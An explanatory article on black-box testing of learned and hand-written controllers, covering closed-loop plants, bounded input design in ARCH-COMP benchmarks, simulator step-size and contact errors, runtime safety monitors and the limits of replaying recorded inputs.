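# Black-box testing of learned controllers with bounded inputs, simulated plants and output ranges

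## The controller, the plant and the three parts of a test

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical system, such as a thermostat, a cruise control or the software that sets the dose on an insulin pump. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that the controller follows. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training, either on recorded data or by trial and error. It is usually a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training program tunes until the results are good. When the network is large, nobody can work out the controller's rule by reading the weights.

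Black-box testing checks such a controller from the outside. A tester connects it to a simulation of the system it controls, supplies inputs from a realistic range, and records what happens. The controller passes if the recorded behaviour stays within an acceptable range. Engineers also test hand-written control software this way, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

### The loop

In control engineering, the plant is the system that a controller steers. It includes the physical machinery, its sensors, its actuators (the motors, valves or coils through which the controller acts) and its surroundings. A simulation of all these is also called the plant. *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, describes an artificial pancreas in which the plant is a person with type 1 diabetes who wears a glucose sensor and an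 insulin pump. The controller reads the sensor and sets the pump, aiming to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Meals are an outside input that raises blood glucose.

The insulin that the controller orders now lowers the reading that it receives later. This arrangement, in which the controller's outputs change the plant and the plant's new state becomes the controller's next input, is a closed loop. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, write it in three lines:

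$$\dot{x} = f(x, u) \qquad \text{(how the plant moves)}$$
$$y = g(x) \qquad \text{(what the sensors report)}$$
$$u = h(y) \qquad \text{(what the controller does)}$$

Here $x$ is the state, the set of numbers that describes the plant at one instant; $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change; $y$ is the measurement; and $u$ is the control action. The function $f$ represents the physics, $g$ the sensors and $h$ the neural network.

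The paper's own example is a car that drives at constant speed $V$ and has to follow a path. Its state consists of the distance $d$ from the path and the angle $\theta$ between the car's heading and the path's direction. Sensors measure both, and the network turns them into a steering rate $u$. For a straight path, the physics reduces to $\dot{d} = V\sin\theta$ and $\dot{\theta} = -u$. The steering changes the angle, the angle changes the distance, and both go back into the network.

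Combining the three equations gives $\dot{x} = f(x, h(g(x)))$. The control action no longer appears as a separate quantity, and the system's motion depends only on its initial state. Most real loops also have an external input. Often this is a reference $r$, the value that the plant should reach, and the controller computes $u = h(y, r)$. It can also be a disturbance such as wind, which enters through $f$. Some controllers also have memory, so $h$ depends on earlier measurements as well as the latest one.

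A tester picks a starting state and an outside input, runs the loop for a fixed time, and records every measured signal throughout the run in what is called a trace.

### A magnet held in the air

One of the field's standard examples is a simple system in which a magnet floats above an electromagnet and can move only up and down. The controller adjusts the magnet's height by setting the current in the coil. The model began as a demonstration in Simulink, a widely used simulation program, and MathWorks' *Design NARMA-L2 Neural Controller in Simulink* explains where the controller comes from.

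The training data describe the plant. A neural network learns to predict the magnet's position a few time steps ahead from recent positions and recent currents. Recent positions, in the plural, because one height alone leaves open whether the magnet is rising or falling; MathWorks' *Maglev Modeling*, a companion example, also predicts the magnet's motion from a series of past positions and currents. The trick is in the form of the prediction:

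$$\text{future position} \approx F + G \cdot u$$

The network computes $F$ and $G$ from the recent past, and $u$ is the current still to be chosen. Setting the predicted position, $F + Gu$, equal to the desired position $r$ and solving for $u$ gives the controller, $u = (r - F)/G$. The controller needs no separate training, but any error in the network's model of the magnet directly affects the current.

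ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition among tools that test and verify systems of this kind, uses an adapted version as a benchmark. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The only input signal is the reference position Ref, which must stay between 1 and 3, and the only output signal is the magnet's actual position Pos. A run lasts 40 seconds with a sample every hundredth of a second, so each signal in the trace is a list of about 4,000 numbers. The requirement is that the magnet settles close to the new value after the reference changes.

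In the more constrained of the benchmark's two versions, the reference takes three constant values, one after another, so three numbers, such as 1.2, 2.8 and 1.9, define the entire input. The magnet climbs and drops during the simulation, and the trace shows whether it settles.

### What makes up a test case

A test case has three parts: an input chosen from a bounded set, a plant to run it on, and a rule that defines which traces are acceptable. For the magnet, these are a reference signal between 1 and 3, the simulated magnet with its coil, and the settling requirement. In another ARCH-COMP benchmark, the plant is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network (one with a memory). The input may vary between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. Such a range, together with its time limits, is called an output range.

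Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan treat the plant and controller together as a single function $M$, which takes a starting state $x_0$ and an outside input signal $r$ and returns an output signal, $y = M(x_0, r)$. A specification $\varphi$ maps each pair $(r, y)$ to true or false. Proving the controller correct means showing that $\varphi$ is true for every permitted $x_0$ and $r$. Refuting it takes only one permitted choice of $x_0$ and $r$ for which $\varphi$ is false. A test evaluates $\varphi$ for one such choice, so a failed test shows that the controller is incorrect, while a passed test shows only that it met the specification in that case.

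Because the three parts are explicit, other people can check the result. Participants in ARCH-COMP submit inputs that they say break a requirement, and Khandait and colleagues check whether each input is within the permitted range and whether the verdict is right.

In ordinary software, the test's input is the program's input. Mandrioli (2022), in *Control-Theoretical Perspective on Feedback-Based Systems Testing*, points out that the two differ when there is feedback. A self-driving car's software receives speed readings from its wheels, but a tester cannot set those readings freely, because if the software opens the throttle, the car accelerates and the reading has to rise. The tester can set whatever comes from outside the loop, including the destination, the movement of a pedestrian and the state of the road. The software does not receive the last two directly.

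In black-box testing, the tester may run the system, record its signals and run it again with another input, but may not read the controller's weights. White-box analysis works from a full description of the system, and grey-box methods lie in between. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. They note that people may also treat a fully known system as a black box when knowledge of its design doesn't help, so the label depends on the tester's choice as well as on the system.

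In one study of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which the Stanford AI Lab summarises in its introduction to the field, the testers found failures even though they had no access to the simulator's internal state and controlled the simulation only through the seed of its random-number generator. An organisation can submit a system to this kind of testing without revealing how it works, which makes the method attractive to outside assessors.

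Testers accept this restriction mainly because of network size. Methods that analyze the weights can prove properties of small networks, but according to Corso and colleagues, networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for them. A black-box test only requires a system that runs, but it doesn't provide a proof.

### Why a list of expected outputs does not work

The familiar way to test a program is to write down inputs with their correct outputs. Given the list 3, 1, 2, every correct sorting routine returns 1, 2, 3, so any other output is a bug. One could test a controller the same way, by recording the currents that a good magnet controller sends to its coil and requiring exactly those currents in later tests.

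A controller's output is hard to judge on its own because many different actions can achieve the same result. Two good drivers may steer differently through the same bend. In Mandrioli's example, a car meets an obstacle, and the test should check whether the car avoids it, not the raw throttle and braking profiles. The requirement concerns the plant, so the controller's output matters only through its effect on the plant.

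Training makes it even harder to test against exact outputs. Tuncali and colleagues started their steering network from random weights and used a search program to adjust them to minimise an objective function. This function adds up the squared distance from the path, the squared angle and the squared steering rate at each step, plus a penalty for ending in the wrong place. No term compares the steering with a prescribed profile, so any set of weights that gives a low total is acceptable. Training again from another random start can produce a network that follows the path equally well with different steering at every moment. A test suite built on exact outputs would then report many failures even though the car drives well.

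Feedback adds its own problem, which a toy plant can illustrate. Suppose the plant's state is a single number, an error that should go to zero, and each action is added to the error. Controller A always removes half of the error, and controller B always removes 60 percent.

| Step | Error under A | Action of A | Error under B | Action of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | −0.500 | 1.000 | −0.600 |
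| 2 | 0.500 | −0.250 | 0.400 | −0.240 |
| 3 | 0.250 | −0.125 | 0.160 | −0.096 |
| 4 | 0.125 | −0.063 | 0.064 | −0.038 |

From step 2 on, the two controllers receive different inputs, so A's actions can't serve as the correct answers for B. Replaying A's recorded errors to B doesn't help, because those errors wouldn't reflect B's own actions, and the test wouldn't show whether B can reduce an error. A rule about the plant avoids this problem. If the rule is that the error must be below 0.1 after four steps, both controllers pass, ending at about 0.063 and 0.026, and a controller that removed only a tenth of the error at each step would fail.

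Two of these difficulties, the many acceptable actions and the feedback, also affect hand-written controllers. But an engineer can use a hand-written controller's formula on paper to work out what the code should produce, and a learned controller has no such formula. Mandrioli describes the general paradox that an artefact that always gave the correct output would itself be a correct version of the program, so nobody would need to write another. Exact comparison is still useful for the narrower task of checking that a copy of a trained network computes the same numbers as the original.

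Rules about behaviour have a weakness too, since an acceptance rule catches only the kinds of misbehaviour its author thought to exclude. Mandrioli illustrates this with a program that identifies leap years. The rule "No odd year is a leap year" is true and catches some bugs, but it misses every mistake about an even year. The toy rule above would likewise pass a controller that drove the error from 1 to 50 and back before the fourth step.

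### From a few dozen weights to a language model

Tuncali and colleagues' steering network has one layer of $N$ neurons between its inputs and its output, and $4N + 1$ adjustable numbers, which is 41 for ten neurons and 4,001 for a thousand. Many robot controllers are far larger and learn from demonstrations. In Scientific American's interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a robotics researcher explains that a person remotely operates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and developers then train a model on the recordings.

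General-purpose language models, which answer questions and write code, are at the far end of the range. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which such models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The test had ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model first had five practice episodes, from which the testers kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting, layout and task details.

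The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra's results varied widely by task. Thirty of its successes came from three tasks that it completed every time: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Across all the models tested, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

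This robot is very different from the magnet, but the tests have the same structure. The scenes vary within set limits, the plant is simulated, and the rule concerns the result. In the coffee task, for example, the rule requires at least 150 millilitres of water to pass through the dripper with at most 5 percent spilled, but it doesn't prescribe how the arm should move.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) presents an index, compiled by a company that sells robot evaluations, in which language models hold the first two places, ahead of every architecture built specifically for robot control. Using a language model makes it harder to say what the controller is. In Artificial Analysis's test, the controller is the model together with the notes and code from practice, so different notes would make a different controller. Anthropic found in its own robotics experiments that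 models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that someone had trained beforehand. A result from the supervised setup applies only to that combination of model and lower controller, so a tester who changes the lower controller has to repeat the test.

*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, lists high latency between commands as one of the remaining limitations. The delay comes partly from the models, which are slow to work out each step, and partly from internet speeds. A real robot keeps moving while the model computes, but a simulator can stop its clock, so a test of such a controller has to specify whether the simulated clock keeps running.

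## Choosing inputs within realistic bounds

To build a test case, a tester first decides which inputs to vary and over what range. These choices can change the test result even when the controller, the plant and the acceptance rule stay the same.

### What a tester can vary

Some tests vary only the starting state. In an ARCH-COMP benchmark with a simulated F-16 fighter jet, the aircraft starts in a steep dive and its collision-avoidance system has to keep it from hitting the ground. In the ranges Khandait and colleagues list, roll starts between 36 and 51 degrees, pitch between −72 and −63, and yaw between −67.5 and −22.5. The test supplies no further input during the run, so these three angles are the whole input.

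Many simulations always start the plant from the same state, usually zero. Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues (2014), in *Search-Based Automated Testing of Continuous Controllers*, compare this to testing a cruise control only on speed increases, which misses every case where the car has to slow down. They instead use a reference signal with one step, which stays at a first value long enough for the plant to settle there, then jumps to a second value. The second half of the run can therefore start from any value the plant can settle at, and two numbers define the input.

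Testers also vary disturbances, such as a push against a walking robot, and sensor noise. Noise needs a new value at every sample, so testers usually limit its size and generate the individual values randomly.

Other road users are harder because they react to what the controlled car does. ARCH-COMP's chasing-cars benchmark has five cars, and the tester sets only the throttle and brake of the first. A fixed algorithm drives the other four, so their reactions are part of the plant and the tester doesn't have to choose them.

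### Where the bounds come from

Physical limits are the easiest bounds to set. A throttle pedal can't go past the floor, so a range of 0 to 100 covers every position. But physical limits are often much wider than the range seen in normal use, and some quantities, such as the number of pedestrians near a road, have no useful physical limit.

The operating conditions that a manufacturer declares narrow the range further. For automated vehicles, these are usually called the operational design domain. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, cites the SAE J3016 standard's definition, which covers the environment, geography, time and traffic in which a system is designed to operate. A tester has to turn such a description into numbers, so "dry roads below 60 km/h" becomes a range of tyre friction and a range of speeds. According to a legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database,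 an automated driving system can by definition manage every situation "reasonably expected" within its domain without further input from the driver. The bounds therefore have to include more than normal conditions, since a driver on dry roads can reasonably expect a broken-down car or roadworks.

Operating conditions can also split one input range into several. In ARCH-COMP's engine benchmark, two requirements apply in normal mode, when the throttle angle is below 61.2 degrees, and another applies in power mode, when it is between 61.2 and 81.2 degrees. An input that crosses 61.2 degrees during a run falls outside both tests.

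Recorded data show which inputs occur and how often, but they are less reliable for setting bounds on extreme inputs. If a tester sets a bound that covers 99.9 percent of recorded trips, a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day will still exceed it about 100 times a day.

### From a continuous signal to ten numbers

A signal that changes over time needs limits on how it changes, as well as a minimum and a maximum. ARCH-COMP's automatic-transmission benchmark is a Simulink model of a car with four gears. Its hand-written controller picks the gear from the throttle, the brake, the engine's load and speed, and the car's speed. The tester supplies a throttle value from 0 to 100 and a brake value from 0 to 325. A 50-second run sampled every hundredth of a second would need about 5,000 values for each pedal, and most random choices of those values would move the pedals back and forth faster than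 a driver could.

The standard solution is to choose the signal's value at a few moments, called control points, and let a formula fill in the rest. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through the benchmark with seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, evenly spaced over the 50 seconds. The throttle points are therefore about 8.3 seconds apart and the brake points 25 seconds apart. An input is now a list of ten numbers:

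$$(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_7,\; b_1, b_2, b_3) \in [0,100]^7 \times [0,325]^3$$

Here each $\theta$ is a throttle value and each $b$ is a brake value. The permitted lists form a ten-dimensional box. Trying just ten values for each number would take ten billion runs, or more than 300 years at one run per second, so testers have to sample or search the box.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues join the control points with a smooth curve called a piecewise cubic Hermite interpolating polynomial (pchip). Unlike some other smooth curves, it never overshoots the points it joins, so a signal stays within the range if its control points do.

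One of the benchmark's requirements, AT1, is that the car's speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. With the brake at zero and full throttle at all seven points, the speed reaches 120.2 at second 20, which violates the requirement. With full throttle at the first three points and zero afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 in those 20 seconds, which satisfies it.

The second result depends on the curve between control points. The third throttle point is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the throttle is falling when the window closes at second 20. By the pchip formula, it is then about 65. If the tester instead held each value constant until the next control point, the same ten numbers would give full throttle until second 25. Up to second 20, the car would receive the same input as in the failing run, reach 120.2 and fail.

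The spacing of the points also limits the inputs, although it isn't part of the stated ranges. With brake points 25 seconds apart, no list of ten numbers can describe a driver who taps the brake for two seconds, even if every brake value in that tap is within range. Adding more points would allow the tap but would also add dimensions to the search space.

### The same ranges with a different signal shape

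ARCH-COMP runs most of its benchmarks with two input formats. In the free format, participants choose how to build the signal, as long as it stays within range. In the fixed format, the signal for the transmission benchmark stays constant between jumps, which occur at most once every five seconds. Uniform random testing draws inputs without learning from earlier runs. Khandait and colleagues report its results in both formats, from ten trials of up to 1,500 runs for each requirement.

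Four of the requirements concern the gearbox. After shifting into a given gear, the car has to stay in it for 2.5 seconds.

| Requirement | Gear | Free format: trials with a failure | Mean runs needed | Fixed format: trials with a failure | Mean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT51 | 1 | 1 of 10 | 923 | 10 of 10 | 20.5 |
| AT52 | 2 | 10 of 10 | 4.1 | 10 of 10 | 74.1 |
| AT53 | 3 | 10 of 10 | 18.6 | 10 of 10 | 1.5 |
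| AT54 | 4 | 3 of 10 | 932 | 10 of 10 | 47.9 |

The means count only the trials that found a failure. For AT51, random testing in the free format found one failing input in roughly 14,400, assuming the nine unsuccessful trials used all their runs. In the fixed format it found about one in 20, with the same car, gearbox software, requirement and pedal ranges.

This is probably because breaking AT51 takes a quick gear change, which jumps in the pedal inputs provoke more easily than slow curves do. ATheNA's engineers, who built a competing tool, studied the model's internals and focused their search on throttle values near 35, 0 and 50 percent in succession, combined with hard braking. But jumps don't always help. For AT52, the free format exposed the failure about 18 times faster, so testing only the fixed format would give a misleading picture of second gear.

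The magnet's neural controller gave a similar result. For a version of its settling requirement with a slightly wider tolerance, random testing in the free format found no violation in ten trials. When the input had exactly three constant stretches, random testing found a violation in four of ten trials.

The shape of an input signal can make a test meaningless. One requirement in the engine benchmark applies only when the throttle angle goes from below 8.8 degrees to above 40, or the reverse, within 0.05 seconds. A controller tested only with slowly changing throttle angles would always pass, because the requirement would never apply.

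Because the choice of inputs matters so much, the competition limits it by requiring participants to justify their free-format settings from the problem's description, without using knowledge of where the failures are. Khandait and colleagues admit that they judge this by common sense.

### Excluding combinations that do not occur

A separate range for each variable permits every combination of values. The transmission box includes full throttle with full brake, and the competition explicitly allows both pedals at once. Random sampling almost always presses both pedals, because there is almost no chance of drawing exactly zero for either one. Drivers can press both pedals at once, but few do so for most of a minute.

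*Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (2020) uses a ban on pressing both pedals at once as its example of an input constraint, and identifies such constraints as a key factor in whether a search for failures is useful in practice. The AT1 failure described above satisfies this constraint because the brake stays at zero throughout, so an ordinary driver could cause it. The constraint would rule out any failure that needs both pedals together.

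The constraint links two variables at every moment:

$$\theta(t) \cdot b(t) = 0 \quad \text{for all } t$$

Drawing inputs at random and discarding those that press the throttle and brake together would discard practically all of them. The 2020 study instead penalizes inputs that break this rule, so the search is less likely to select them. Another option is to encode both pedals as a single number between −1 and 1, with positive values for the throttle and negative ones for the brake. No input in this range can press both pedals, even between control points, where two separately interpolated signals could overlap.

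Some inputs are unrealistic because of their speed. A rate limit caps how much a value can change from one control point to the next:

$$|\theta_{i+1} - \theta_i| \le r \cdot (t_{i+1} - t_i)$$

If a foot needs 0.2 seconds to press the throttle to the floor, $r$ is 500 per second. The smooth curves in the transmission example stay far below that, while a jump exceeds any limit. A tester who finds a failure with a jump can rerun the test with a 0.2-second ramp instead, to see whether the failure still occurs.

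Engineers can write such rules by hand for two pedals, but not for traffic, where the speeds, gaps and lane changes of a dozen cars depend on each other in ways that nobody can list. A tester can instead train a model to learn these relations from recordings of real inputs, then use it to generate new inputs or to reject candidates to which it assigns a very low probability. But recordings contain few emergencies, so the model may also reject the rare inputs that the tester most needs.

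### Bounds that are too wide or too narrow

If the bounds are too wide, the tests produce failures that never occur in use. Engineers lose time investigating them, and may retune the controller for an impossible case in a way that makes it perform worse in normal ones. If the bounds are too narrow, the tests miss real failures. This is usually worse, because engineers can inspect the input that caused a false failure and dismiss it, but they can't tell a missed failure from a pass.

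That is a reason to start with wide bounds and remove unrealistic inputs afterwards. But wide bounds can also hide real failures, because a search normally stops at the first counterexample. If the first counterexample for AT1 has both pedals pressed, the tester may dismiss it and never see the failure with full throttle and no brake. A tester who dismisses a counterexample therefore has to add the missing constraint and search again.

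Narrowing the input range even a little can hide a failure. In *MiL Testing of Highly Configurable Continuous Controllers*, Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues describe a faulty controller whose reference steps from one value between 0 and 1 to another. The controller met its stability requirement on more than 95 percent of the input space. It failed in a small region where the first value was between 0.8 and 0.9 and the second was below 0.1, and the worst case they found was a step from 0.82 to 0.08. A tester who had limited the reference to values between 0.1 and 0.8 would have passed this controller.

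Fixing an input at a single value is the narrowest way to bound it. In one industrial case, a car controller had six configuration parameters that engineers adjust to suit the hardware, and the researchers' earlier tests had kept all six constant. The new tests varied each parameter within a set range, such as 3.5 to 4 for one and 0 to 0.13 for another, which increased the input from two numbers to eight. The search then found critical violations that both the earlier tests and the engineers' manual tests had missed.

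### When the deployed system leaves the tested range

However carefully a tester sets the bounds, the deployed system will sometimes receive an input outside them. Passed tests don't show how the system will handle such an input, so it has to detect the input and switch to a safer way of operating. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes this shift in research on automated driving. The operational design domain began as a fixed description of where a car may drive. Engineers now also use it during driving to detect when the car is approaching a limit and restrict what the car does before its performance becomes unsafe.

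Noticing that a car has left its operating conditions is the hard part. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that such incidents had continued despite corrective steps taken after similar ones in May. A freeway closed to all cars can still have the right road type, weather and speed limit, so a monitor that checks those conditions one by one would raise no alarm. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), and it in effect narrowed its operating conditions by suspending them in its other markets too.

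The alarm also has to come early enough for the fallback to work. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) distinguishes three sets of states. The safe set contains every acceptable state. The recoverable set, which is usually smaller, contains the states from which the fallback can bring the plant back without leaving the safe set. The trigger set lies inside the recoverable set, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the plant is outside the trigger set. The paper describes confusing the safe set with the recoverable set as a common error.

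A car driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared. At 10 metres from the wall, its state is still safe because it hasn't hit anything, but no fallback can prevent a crash. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to react, the monitor has to raise the alarm at least 35 metres from the wall.

*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) applies the idea to a walking robot, whose recoverable set can't be derived analytically. A learned monitor estimates whether the robot can still avoid a fall. It switches from the walking controller to a balancing controller if it predicts that the robot can't recover, or if its estimate is highly uncertain. The uncertainty rule matters most for unfamiliar inputs, where even a confident prediction would be unreliable. In simulation, the monitor raised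 no false alarms during undisturbed walking or gentle pushes. Under the hardest pushes, the torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a high-confidence prediction of failure.

That is enough time to start a protective movement, but the monitor has also been tested only within a limited range. The simulation varied the robot's physical properties at random within set limits. The paper's expectation of fewer failures on real hardware assumes that the real robot's properties fall well within those limits.

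The monitor and the fallback therefore need tests too, with inputs that go beyond the controller's bounds. Such a test passes even if the controller fails, as long as the monitor reacts in time and the fallback keeps the plant safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tests a mobile robot this way by injecting faults. A decision module predicts the robot's motion and, when necessary, switches from an uncertified controller to one of several safer ones. In a simulation that used the same equations as the module, predicting one step ahead was enough to guarantee safety. The researchers then used a simulator that included effects those equations left out to find how far ahead the module had to predict in practice. Runs on the physical robot confirmed that the result was close to correct.

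## Simulating the plant

Once a tester has chosen an input, the simulator calculates how the plant responds. It advances in small time steps, passing measurements to the controller and control actions back to the plant.

### One step of the loop

The magnet benchmark is simple enough to work through by hand. MathWorks describes its plant with a single equation of motion, which Jafari, in *Magnetic Levitation System*, a lab handout from Oklahoma State University, writes as

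$$\ddot{y} = -g + \frac{\alpha}{M}\cdot\frac{i^2\,\mathrm{sgn}(i)}{y} - \frac{\beta}{M}\,\dot{y}$$

Here $y$ is the magnet's height above the electromagnet, $\dot{y}$ its speed, $\ddot{y}$ its acceleration and $i$ the current in the coil. Gravity $g$ pulls the magnet down, the field pushes it up (more weakly the higher it is), and friction slows it. The term $\mathrm{sgn}(i)$ is 1 for a positive current and −1 for a negative one, which pulls the magnet down instead. The handout sets the mass $M$ to 3, the field strength $\alpha$ to 15, the friction coefficient $\beta$ to 12 and $g$ to 9.8, and the current ranges from −1 to 4 amperes. The benchmark's own file may use other values. With the handout's, the equation becomes

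$$\ddot{y} = -9.8 + \frac{5\,i^2\,\mathrm{sgn}(i)}{y} - 4\dot{y}$$

Suppose the magnet is at rest at height 2 and the reference has just jumped to 2.5. One step of 0.01 seconds then goes as follows.

1. The simulator reads the state, which is height 2 and speed 0.
2. It works out what the sensor reports. With a noise value of 0.003, the reading is 2.003.
3. It calls the controller with this reading and the reference. Say the controller asks for 5 amperes.
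4. It applies the actuator's delay, which is zero here, and its limits. The coil gets 4 amperes.
5. It integrates the equation, which means adding up the motion over the step. The acceleration is −9.8 + 5 × 16/2 − 0 = 30.2, so after 0.01 seconds the speed is 0.302. Euler's method, the simplest one, moves the magnet at the speed it had when the step began. That was zero, so the height stays at 2.000.
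6. It records the signals, advances the clock and starts again.

A simulator without the 4-ampere limit would have calculated an acceleration of 52.7. A test using that simulator could pass a controller that relies on a stronger coil than the plant has.

The physics simulation often needs shorter time steps than the controller does. In the robot simulations of *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), the controller acts 50 times a second, while the physics advances in steps of 0.005 or 0.002 seconds. The simulator therefore takes four or ten physics steps per controller decision and holds the target joint positions constant between decisions.

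### Step size, method and delay

Euler's result in step 5 is slightly wrong. The exact solution after 0.01 seconds is a height of 2.0015 and a speed of 0.2959, because the magnet starts to rise during the step and friction starts to slow it. Heun's method calculates the acceleration at the start of the step and again at its estimated end, then averages the two. It gives 2.0015 and 0.2960 but takes twice the computation.

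A height error of 0.0015 is small next to the benchmark's tolerance, which is 0.065 when the reference is 2. But a run has about 4,000 steps, so its accuracy depends on whether the errors fade or grow. Under a constant current that balances gravity at height 2, the magnet settles there by itself, and Euler's method reproduces this well at 0.01 seconds per step. With steps longer than about 0.8 seconds, the same method makes the simulated magnet swing wider and wider, and a tester would wrongly blame the controller for the failure.

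Long steps can also hide failures. A ball moving at 10 metres per second covers 4 centimetres in a 4-millisecond step, so it can be in front of a thin wall at one step and behind it at the next without the simulator detecting a collision.

One fixed step size rarely suits a whole run. *A Study of Fixed versus Adaptive Step Sizes for Phasor Dynamics Simulations* (2026) measured the error of each step in simulated power grids. Fixed steps were needlessly accurate while the grid was calm and too inaccurate during faults. Even at a quarter of an AC cycle, some steps had errors of around 1 percent. Adaptive methods shorten the step when the plant changes quickly, but they can cause errors when two simulators run side by side and exchange values. In an example from *Co-simulation errors due to step size changes* (2025), a sudden cut in step size made an early discrepancy between the two simulators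 persist. With a different starting speed, however, the variable step did better than the fixed one.

Delay can change a test result even if the integration is perfect. In the toy plant from the first section, controller A halves the error at each step and passes, ending at about 0.063 against a limit of 0.1. If every measurement arrives one step late, the error goes from 1 to 0.5, 0, −0.25 and −0.25, and A fails because it keeps correcting an error that is already gone. With a delay of three steps, the swings in the error grow without limit. Real delays come from cameras, motors and the time the network takes to compute. A simulator that stops its clock while the network computes omits that computing time.

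### Contact

Contact is hard to integrate because the force on an object can jump from zero to a very large value in an instant. Physics engines, the programs that simulate moving bodies, handle this in different ways. MuJoCo, an engine popular in robotics, lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart over several steps. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) shows that this causes errors that shrink as the step gets shorter, and uses a solver that shortens the step only around an impact. *Ostrich* (2026) compared engines on a robot driving over a pallet and found that the largest usable step varied by orders of magnitude between them. MuJoCo started to lose accuracy at 2 milliseconds.

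PhysX, another widely used engine, pushes overlapping bodies apart within a single step. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found that this was determining test results. In one episode, a learned controller called LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. Within one step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, though the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

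The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection, which mishandled the small pieces that make up a thin wall. The engine typically calculated that the can and basket overlapped by 21.5 millimetres when they weren't touching. Removing that overlap in one 4-millisecond step requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second. Zhou and colleagues then tested the can without a robot, placing it in the basket at 300 positions. PhysX threw the can out at 91 percent of the positions and MuJoCo at 5 percent, although a stiffer contact setting raised MuJoCo's figure to 42 percent.

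On the five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained such a false ejection. After Zhou and colleagues repaired the threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before, while its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed. The fault also produced false passes, because a can that flies up sometimes lands back in the basket. Of 19 successes that contained an ejection, 10 became failures when the researchers replayed them with the ejection slowed down.

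### What a bound on the error can guarantee

For smooth equations, mathematicians can prove a bound on how far a simulated trace strays from the exact solution. If that bound is 0.01 and the simulated magnet always stays at least 0.02 inside its limits, the exact solution stays within them too. This guarantee covers only the equations, so if they use the wrong friction coefficient, the exact solution won't match the real magnet's motion.

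Worst-case bounds tend to grow too fast to be useful over a long run. In *Practical Bounds of Dynamic System Simulator for Stability Verification*, Kim (2025) bounds how far apart two simulated states can be after one step. In the paper's example, two states that start a distance $D$ apart are at most $1.35D + 0.047$ apart after 0.01 seconds. Over 100 steps, or one second, the factor of 1.35 alone multiplies $D$ by about $10^{13}$, even though every simulated run in the region studied converges to the same point.

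Kim avoids this problem by simulating a single step from many closely spaced starting states and using the bound to cover the gaps between them. If all of these states end the step far enough inside a region, then no state in the region can leave it. Repeating the check on smaller and smaller regions shows how close to the target the plant must end up. With 500 starting states, the edge of the region shrank from 10 to 1.28, measured as $x^2/2$, and with 5,000 it shrank to 0.040. More starting states wouldn't have helped, because the constant 0.047 comes from a jump in the equation and remains however closely the states are spaced.

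Kim also applied the method to a simulated pendulum whose controller combines a conventional rule with a neural network trained by trial and error. The calculation used 2.25 million starting states and took about eight minutes. A finite number of runs can therefore cover a continuous range of inputs, at least for a plant with two state variables. But Kim assumes that the numerical solution is close to the exact one, so his proof strictly applies only to the simulator.

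### Why replaying recorded inputs is not enough

Leaving out the plant makes a controller easier to test. The tester feeds the controller measurements from a recording, such as one of a person driving, and compares its actions with the person's. This is an open-loop test, because the controller's actions do not affect the measurements it receives next.

The path-following car from the first section, with its distance $d$ from the path, angle $\theta$ and steering rate $u$, shows the problem. Suppose the human driver stayed exactly on a straight path at 20 metres per second, so every recorded distance and angle is zero. Take two controllers:

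$$u_1 = -0.01 \qquad\qquad u_2 = -0.01 + 0.05\,d + 2\,\theta$$

On the recording, both controllers give −0.01 at every moment where the driver gave 0, so they get the same excellent score. In closed loop, the car under $u_1$ is 2.5 metres off the path after five seconds and still turning away, while under $u_2$ it settles 20 centimetres from the path. The controllers differ only in the terms that correct the car's course, and those terms are zero throughout the recording because the driver never strayed from the path.

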